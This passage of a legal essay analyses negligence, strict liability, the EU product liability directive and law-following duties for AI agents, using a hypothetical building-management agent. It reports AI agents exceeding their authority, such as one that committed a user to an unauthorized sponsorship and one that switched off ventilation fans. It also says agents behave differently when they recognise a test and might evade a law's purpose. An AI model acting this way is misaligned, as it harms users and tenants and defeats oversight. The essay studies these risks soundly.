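A court cannot keep dividing accident figures into smaller groups, because each group would end up with too few accidents to measure. Abbott would resist such divisions even where the figures existed. On his view, self-driving cars that hit fewer cars in total but more white ones are an improvement, as long as the white-car collisions are no more serious. Nobody minds which color of car gets hit, but a similar result would be much harder to accept from a building agent that prevented accidents overall while often missing warnings from tenants who wrote in poor English. Courts should at least adjust for conditions the company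 selected, such as the type of road, and should be suspicious of a good total when the errors fall mainly on one group of people.

Someone also has to define the activity being compared. Suppose that each year, in every 100,000 flats, human managers let 200 tenants fall on bad stairs and 2 suffer gas poisoning, while agents let 120 fall and 10 suffer poisoning. Agents are better if the activity is managing flats, with 130 injuries against 202, but five times worse if it is dealing with gas faults. Counting injuries also treats a sprained ankle the same as brain damage. At £5,000 a fall and £1 million a poisoning, the human managers cause £3 million of harm and the agents £10.6 million. Diamantis's test counts how often an algorithm causes injury, so in a case like this it needs to weight injuries by severity.

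Rare disasters are harder to deal with. At a human rate of one poisoning per 50,000 boilers a year, the developer would need a record of about 150,000 boiler-years without a poisoning to be 95% confident that its agent was safer. The property company, with 400 boilers, would need 375 years. Pooling records from many landlords would provide enough data, but copies of one agent can all fail together. Suppose an agent looks after 100,000 boilers for nine years without a poisoning, when human managers would have had about two a year. In the tenth year, a faulty update makes it discard gas warnings, and 50 tenants are poisoned. Its ten-year average is five a year, more than double the human rate, but it would have passed the test in each of the first nine years.

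The most serious objection is that there may be no liability when someone is hurt. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the reporter asked whether there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis replied that "the answer is yes" if the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

Courts, by contrast, make a human driver who runs a red light pay for the resulting injury, even after thirty years of safe driving. If the building agent had halved gas poisonings but ignored the yellow-flame message in its context window, Diamantis's test would give the tenant nothing, although a £100 visit would have protected her. The company would also have little financial reason to find out why its agent ignored her. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, warns more generally against reducing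 reasonableness to averageness because averages suit automation. *Just Strict Liability* goes further in the victim's favor, arguing that even a reasonable decision to replace human care with a machine can wrong the person the machine injures.

Diamantis defends his rule by arguing that a more demanding one would slow innovation and that his makes everyone safer overall. That is a reason to be lenient about errors that nobody could have prevented at reasonable expense, but a poor reason to excuse ones that were inexpensive to avoid. Abbott's use of averages is better, because a good record only means that the maker is judged under a negligence test, and the court still examines what the machine did. A good record can also help a deployer show that it chose its agent carefully.

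### People judged against computers

Abbott's more radical proposal is to hold people to the machine's standard. If a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.6 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 169 feet to stop and hits the child at roughly 20 mph. A court today might not find the driver negligent. In Abbott's example, the same model of car under automated control stops in about 100 feet, so under the proposed standard the driver would be liable for doing worse than the reasonable computer.

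Courts would not use the machine standard if no such machine existed at the time, if the defendant could not get one, if it was prohibitively expensive (such as a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million), or if something more important, such as a regulation, required a person to do the job.

Abbott considers a milder test that still compares the driver with a person, but one who uses a machine when that is sensible. The driver's mistake would then be choosing to drive herself. Abbott rejects this test with an example. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe on black ice, and a careful driver skids on black ice. Abbott argues that the milder test would make her liable because self-driving cars are safer overall, even though a self-driving car would probably have skidded too.

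The ordinary causation requirement already solves most of this problem. If the self-driving car would probably have skidded too, the driver's decision not to use it made no difference, and she should win. The milder test can therefore produce the result Abbott wants without requiring people to brake as well as a computer.

It is also closer to the precedent of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without radios. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each towing three coal barges, passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight on March 8, 1928. Four other tows had sheltered there that afternoon after hearing the morning's radio forecast. The evening forecast was worse, predicting winds "fresh to strong", but neither tug had a proper receiver. The master of the *Montrose* said he would have put in if he had heard such a report. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a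 barge.

Judge Learned Hand decided that prudent masters who had received the second forecast would have sheltered. The rarity of radios did not excuse the owners, because he considered some precautions too important to omit even if a whole trade omitted them. He compared the tugs' masters with masters who had radios. Nobody expected a master to detect a distant storm without one.

A landlord who runs a building from a paper notebook is in a similar position to the tugs' owners. If a cheap, reliable reminder system would have reminded the landlord of the yellow flame before the leak, a court could find the landlord careless for not using one. The evidence for the radios was unusually strong, though, because four masters had heard a forecast and acted on it that afternoon. A tenant would need comparable evidence that landlords with such systems catch old gas warnings.

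### Professionals who do not use AI

English law may be moving in the same direction for professionals. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. Its drafters, Lavy and colleagues, consulted experts including Ryan Abbott but did not adopt a machine comparator. Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the statement treats the decision to use AI as "no different" from the decision to use any other professional tool.

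Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the statement's three examples:

- A radiologist does without an affordable AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumors.
- An auditor does without AI when checking a huge number of similar transactions for fraud, where people could not practically review each one.
- A solicitor fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

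The auditor's case is the easiest because, without the machine, no one would check most of the transactions. The radiologist's case is harder because a person can read the scan instead, and may do it well.

English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that a doctor meets this test if a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, and that the later *Bolitho* case added that their opinion must be logically defensible. So a radiologist who works without the AI system has a good defence if many responsible radiologists still do the same, unless their reasons no longer make sense. Working without the system will become harder to defend as it gets better and cheaper.

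Strong test results would make that defense harder to sustain in general medicine too. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80% of a large set of simulated emergency cases, while physicians working without it correctly diagnose 40%.

A physician who got one of those emergency cases wrong did what most other physicians did, but she fell short of the machine in most of the cases she missed. Such results would not show that physicians who work without the system are careless, because simulated cases differ from real ones and a physician who uses the system may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

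Figures like these could still help patients prove causation. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that a patient must show what would probably have happened with proper care, which may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have said. In the hypothetical test, physicians were wrong in 60 cases out of 100 and the system in 20. Even if all 20 of the system's errors were among the 60 cases the physicians missed, it was right in the other 40, or 67% of the 60. That exceeds the "more likely than not" threshold for the diagnosis, but the patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the harm. A court would also want evidence about the particular patient, and Mandagere notes that experts can sometimes supply it by experiment. For example, they could run the system on the patient's records as they stood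 on the day.

Doctors cannot protect themselves just by doing what the system suggests. The Taskforce also treats a failure to understand or supervise an AI tool as evidence of negligence, though Clyde & Co acknowledge that this is awkward to apply when the system may be more accurate than the person supervising it. For now, a doctor who disagrees with the system is in the strongest position if she recorded her reasons at the time.

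### Standards that no person can meet

Kolt warns that AI agents might someday write laws that impose "stratospheric standards of care" no human could meet, such as a duty to watch for an unfathomable number of risks. The warning rests on the principle that people must be able to follow the law in practice. A human judge who adopted a machine comparator could create the same problem. For example, an agent can score 8,000 hazards in a building every night, while a person who spent one minute on each would need about 133 hours for a single round.

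Abbott replies that the law already holds some people to a standard they cannot meet. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. When machines outperform everyone, all human drivers will be unable to meet the standard, as that man was. The child's injuries are just as bad whether the driver was careless or was limited by human ability.

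Drivers may be able to afford this. Suppose someone drives 10,000 miles a year, with a risk of 3 injuries per million miles and an average cost of $50,000 per injury. She would expect to pay $1,500 a year if she were liable for every injury, and $750 if courts blamed her for only half. Insurance could cover the difference, and people who love driving could pay it.

But the old man in *Roberts* fell below a standard that most drivers could meet. If nobody can meet the standard, a finding of negligence no longer separates careful drivers from careless ones. Abbott accepts that the rule would make people "essentially strictly liable" for accidents. Lawmakers who want that result can openly enact strict liability for human drivers without calling careful drivers negligent. The label would do more damage in medicine, where it can hurt a doctor's reputation and where patients need doctors willing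 to take difficult cases.

The milder comparator, a careful person who uses sensible tools, avoids most of this harm because people can meet that standard. A landlord with three flats cannot remember every message for fourteen months or score hazards all night, but she can pay £5 a month for a service that reminds her about unresolved gas reports. If she declines the service and a boiler leaks, a court can fairly blame her for that decision.

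## Standards that do not depend on a comparison

Because the choice of comparator can reverse the result of a case, some scholars and lawmakers would instead ask whether the company met an objective duty, whether the product was safe, whether its design kept people in control, or whether the agent itself broke the law. These questions avoid some of the problems with comparators, but judges tend to return to comparisons when they have to decide how much care or safety is enough.

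### Objective duties for an agent without intentions

Many legal rules, such as those on deceit, require a particular state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, worry that such rules could excuse harm done with AI, because current programs do not have intentions in the way people do. Ayres and Balkin would hold AI programs to objective standards of conduct, which apply regardless of what the actor had in mind. In practice, the duty to meet these standards would fall on the people and companies that design, train and use the programs.

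One proposed method is for courts to presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to require a certain level of care. Where a legal rule now depends on whether a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, it would depend instead on whether the people behind the AI took reasonable care. Where people already owe a stricter duty, that duty would apply to AI too.

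The highest duty of care Ayres and Balkin mention is a fiduciary's. A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of her own, such as a trustee or a lawyer. A company that used an AI agent to manage a family's trust fund would owe the family that care. They write that, in general, nobody should get a reduced duty "by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

Ayres and Balkin accept that people often deserve the gentler tests that depend on state of mind, because fear of liability can silence someone with something worth saying. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the defendant was aware people might see his messages as threatening. Software does not fear liability, but its developers do, and a developer who had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician might train its model to refuse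 questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a deliberate lie about a public figure just because listeners want to hear it. Their reply does not cover honest mistakes, which the gentler test exists to protect.

The proposal changes little for the poisoned tenant, because negligence law already ignores intentions. It would matter more if the building were sold, because a buyer's claim for deceit over the agent's false answer about gas faults could fail if no human lied. Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the seller took reasonable care with the agent. A seller that had never tested whether its agent searched the archive before answering would probably lose.

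Presuming that an AI agent intended the harm it could foresee goes too far. American law normally treats someone as intending a result only if they want it or are substantially certain it will happen. A poisoning with a 1 in 500 chance is foreseeable but far from certain. If a court presumed that the agent intended it, the law would treat a careless landlord like a deliberate poisoner. Liability insurers, which commonly exclude deliberate injuries, might then refuse to pay the tenant.

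Courts can avoid this by using only the second method, but "reasonable care" does not specify how much care is required. The ban on reduced duties makes the human standard a minimum, but it does not settle whether the company must also use a memory that no human manager has.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability would make most disputes about memory and foresight irrelevant. Suppose a statute required the property company to pay whenever one of its boilers poisoned someone. The tenant would only have to prove the leak and her injury, and the court would not need to ask what the agent had stored or retrieved.

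The company would still have a reason to be careful. If a boiler had a 1 in 500 risk of causing a £1 million injury, the company's expected bill would be £2,000, so it would pay for the £100 visit. If the risk were 1 in 50,000, the expected bill would be £20 and the company would skip the visit, as the Hand formula allows. It would have to compensate the tenant even so if that boiler leaked and injured her.

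Strict liability would also remove the company's incentive to store less information and forecast less. If the company has to pay whether or not it could foresee the harm, a good forecast can only save it money.

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that American product liability law imposes liability without fault for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. But most wrong AI outputs come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. Courts commonly judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and asking whether the developer could reasonably have made it safer, which is close to a negligence test.

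Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help the tenant if the agent ignored her message because its training material hardly mentioned gas faults. However, she may find it harder to prove what the training data lacked than to prove that the agent ignored her.

Herbosch would also adapt a rule that some American courts use in medical cases, which awards damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If an inspection had only a 40% chance of finding the fault, the tenant would normally get nothing, because the inspection probably would not have helped. Under the lost-chance rule she would get 40% of £1 million, or £400,000.

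The main argument against strict liability is still Abbott's argument that it could delay useful technology. Herbosch adds that early customers pay for what an AI system does for them today, while much of the benefit of improving it goes to other people later. Developers cannot charge those people, so heavy liability may stop work that would be worth its cost. How serious this is depends on the size of the liability. If all 400 boilers carried a risk of 1 in 50,000, the expected cost would be £8,000 a year, which a landlord could insure against. An agent whose mistakes could injure thousands of people at once would be much harder to insure.

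### The European Union's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, will apply a form of strict liability to software across the European Union. It replaces rules from 1985, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges must consider what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected.

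Several provisions bear directly on AI agents:

| Subject | Position under the directive | Possible effect in a case about an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after release | Courts consider the effect of any ability to keep learning | The developer cannot easily excuse behavior it did not expect |
| Later updates | The manufacturer answers for defects that its own updates introduce | A faulty update that discards gas warnings is the developer's responsibility |
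| Warnings | A warning does not make a defective product safe | "AI can make mistakes" is a weak defense |
| Products meant to prevent harm | Courts consider a failure to prevent it, as with a smoke alarm | An agent sold to catch safety reports should catch them |
| Better products | A better product does not by itself prove a defect | A rival that acts on 95% of warnings does not settle the case |
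| Missing records | Courts presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires | A developer gains little by keeping no log |

According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". If continued learning substantially changes a product, the law treats it as newly released on the date of the change, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

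The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine a model's internals. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely and does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can still contest every part of the claim.

If the building were in an EU country that had adopted these rules, the tenant could sue the developer. She would argue that people are entitled to expect an agent sold to handle safety reports not to lose track of a reported yellow flame. The developer could avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. That would be difficult, since researchers have already shown that agents often ignore facts they have retrieved.

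The property company would normally fall outside the directive, because it only uses the agent. But a company counts as a manufacturer if it builds a product for its own use or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the branding rule to businesses that sell agents under their own names, which will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. A landlord that puts its name on an agent it bought might take on the same liability, even if it wrote none of the code.

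The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, which matters because many of the mistakes agents make in offices cause only that kind of loss. For example, the directive would not have helped Jake Moffatt recover the bereavement discount that Air Canada's chatbot had promised.

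Nobody yet knows how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an AI agent. People have long experience with kettles, but few have any idea how often an agent should be allowed to miss a message. If a judge decides that the public expects at least the care of a competent human manager, the standard again depends on a comparison with a human. If the judge relies on an advertisement promising that the agent "never forgets", the developer may face a standard that no current agent can meet.

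### Late laws and uncovered harms

Many countries were far from ready in late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026):

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
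| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some have made progress since then. Austria published a draft and accepted comments until November 12, but as of December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Injured people can lose their claims when a government is late in putting a directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and courts generally do not let one private party enforce it directly against another. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where they cannot, a tenant might have to rely on the older product rules, under which the status of standalone software is less certain.

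National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. Finland will still deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep that defense for most products. CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too, so a tenant in Belfast could have a claim that a tenant in London lacks.

The directive leaves claims against careless deployers to each country's ordinary law. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring such claims. Herbosch describes one idea in it, under which a victim who proved fault and harm would not have had to prove that the fault caused the harm. The EU withdrew the proposal, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left.

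Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. A Green member told colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The new product rules, however, already cover exploding chargers and defective AI systems that injure people. The stronger case for another law rests on the harms those rules leave out, such as those caused by a landlord's careless use of a product that is not defective.

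### Duties about design

Product law requires an agent to be safe enough, but a developer might prefer a list of features to build. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers one in a "Reasonable Agent Standard", which is based on whether a system's design keeps its users informed and in control.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), a way of reaching his goal that he had not authorized. When he said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

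Yao would require four things:

1. Verification gates. Before an action that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people, the agent describes its plan and waits for approval.
2. Epistemic transparency. When the agent recommends something important, the user can see its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. Runtime grounding. During a long task, the system keeps checking that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It might do this by renewing permissions, limiting the number of tool calls or having another system review the work.
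4. Forensic logging. The developer or deployer keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals in a form that reveals tampering. If records are missing, a court may draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

The standard works much like a rule, because a company can check for these features before it deploys an agent, and a judge can check for them without expertise in machine learning. Some coding agents already ask permission before they edit files or run commands. Yao notes that these requests guard against technical risks, while acts such as spending money or publishing an accusation matter more legally.

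Users can often switch such requests off. Yao would shift some of the blame to users who make an informed choice to do so, but only within limits. For example, a user who lets an agent send routine replies has not permitted it to invent accusations against a third person.

The standard would have worked well for the agent that turned off the ventilation fans to reduce noise complaints. Switching off the fans affects tenants, so the agent would have had to ask first, and a competent manager would have refused. The standard works less well for the yellow flame, because the agent's mistake was to do nothing, and an agent that overlooks a message has no plan to submit for approval. Periodic checks might have caught the problem if the developer had included unresolved safety reports in them.

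Approval also protects nobody if the manager has stopped reading the requests. The building receives 2,000 messages a month, so an agent that asked for approval on one in ten would send 200 requests. After several hundred harmless ones, the manager might approve a dangerous one in a second. The developer would still have every required feature, and a record that a human had approved the mistake. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to the gates and that nobody has tested whether the standard improves their decisions. A court could ask how often the gates stop real errors, but it would then be measuring performance rather than checking for features.

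Yao is also generous to deployers when an agent abandons the user's goal entirely. Yao compares such an agent to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business, since the employer is not liable for accidents that employee causes. The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable. The company that chose the agent would therefore pay less the further the agent strayed, and a tenant might have to pursue a developer that was abroad or bankrupt.

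### Law-following AI

Design duties still fall on companies, but *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed placing legal duties on the agents themselves. Developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. O'Keefe and his colleagues are especially worried about government, where human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders but obedient "AI henchmen" might not.

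Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

Laws bind only legal persons, so O'Keefe says that telling an AI agent to follow them is a bit like telling a cow to follow them. O'Keefe describes two ways around this problem.

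Under the "fictive" approach, the test is whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This needs no new legal status, and it matches what people usually mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawmakers already use it. As Kolt notes, California's and New York's laws on advanced AI refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the model's conduct would have been negligent in a sane adult.

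The "actual" approach gives the agent legal duties of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues would make it a "legal actor", which has duties but not necessarily any rights. The law already treats young children in roughly the opposite way, giving them rights but few duties. They compare an agent to a knife that could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade. If such a knife existed, it would be reasonable to require it to retract.

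### Acts that no human could perform

O'Keefe's main argument against the fictive approach is that once agents do things no human can do, such as delegating work to copies of themselves, a judge would have to ask whether those acts would have been legal if a human had done them.

Suppose the building agent runs as 400 copies, one for each flat, with a shared memory store. The tenant reports the flame while visiting a neighbor, so the copy for the neighbor's flat stores her message. The copy for her own flat later accepts the contractor's certificate. A judge using the fictive approach could imagine one manager who forgot a warning, or two employees who never spoke to each other. The forgetful manager looks more careless than the two employees, and knowing about human managers would not help the judge choose the right comparison. Under the actual approach, lawmakers could treat copies that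 share a memory store as one actor.

The fictive approach also cannot handle laws written only for AI. Suppose a statute prohibited agents from erasing gas reports from their memory stores. No human could break that law, so asking whether a human would have broken it cannot establish whether an agent did.

These problems make the fictive approach difficult only when a case depends on the agent's copies, speed or memory. If an agent sends a fraudulent invoice, a judge can easily imagine a person sending it. A judge can also easily imagine a manager who reads about a yellow flame and does nothing that day. O'Keefe claims only that the actual approach is better in some cases.

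For the tenant, the main advantage of the actual approach is that it could make the property company liable in the way an employer is. An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee committed a wrong, and an agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. If the agent owed the tenant a duty of care and breached it, the company might have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. That would be a large change in England, where nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's actions. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that developers and users would remain responsible for their own conduct.

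Some critics object that an agent has no mind and so cannot break a law that requires intent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention consists largely of a plan or tendency to pursue a goal, which a court could look for in an agent. The objection hardly matters in a negligence case, which does not require intent, but someone must still decide what counts as reasonable care for an agent.

It is also uncertain how to make agents obey the law. Kolt considers disabling agents that break it or confiscating their assets, but doubts that such threats would deter agents as they deter people. Tests of obedience are not fully reliable either, because agents often recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. An agent might also obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. If the building agent had to keep repair costs as low as the law allowed, it might classify the yellow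 flame as a cosmetic fault so that no legal deadline applied.

Kolt would prefer agents that treat the law as a reason for acting even when nobody is watching. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "internal point of view". Kolt regards it as an open question whether researchers can design agents that reliably take this view.

### Corporations as a precedent

Kolt's comparison with corporations and governments suggests a reply to O'Keefe's worry about judging inhuman actors. Courts decide whether a multinational company took reasonable care, even though no person can work in fifty countries at once.

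The corporate precedent supports the actual approach better than the fictive one. A company has legal duties of its own, so a court does not ask whether a human in its position would have broken the law. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law regulates companies through the people who act for them. Those people can refuse an order, warn a regulator, testify or go to prison, and the company itself can lose money. An AI agent has no assets of its own, and it will refuse an illegal order only if its developer has succeeded in building it to do so. Corporations therefore show that an actor without a human mind can have legal duties, but they are weaker evidence that duties alone will control it.

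Kolt also doubts that obedience to existing law would be enough. Billions of agents may one day make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Suppose 1,000 landlords in a city use agents to search old court records, and each agent lawfully rejects the same applicant over a ten-year-old eviction suit, leaving him with nowhere to live. When people did the searching, some landlords would have missed the suit and rented to him.

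Companies have caused harms of this kind too. Many factories could each emit a lawful amount of smoke and together make a city's air dangerous. Legislatures eventually set emission limits, which shows that the law can deal with such harms. But they often took decades to do so, and companies can deploy agents far faster than that.

Powerful actors also influence the laws that apply to them. Companies do this by lobbying, and AI agents may do it more directly, because officials have started using AI to write laws. Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023. If a government asked an agent to draft the rules for agents, the agent might make them lenient.

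These are good reasons to keep updating the law and to have people check what AI systems draft, but they don't justify letting agents ignore existing laws. A legal duty to have gas boilers inspected protects tenants whether or not the landlord uses an agent, and an agent that skipped the inspections to save money would endanger them even if many other laws needed rewriting.
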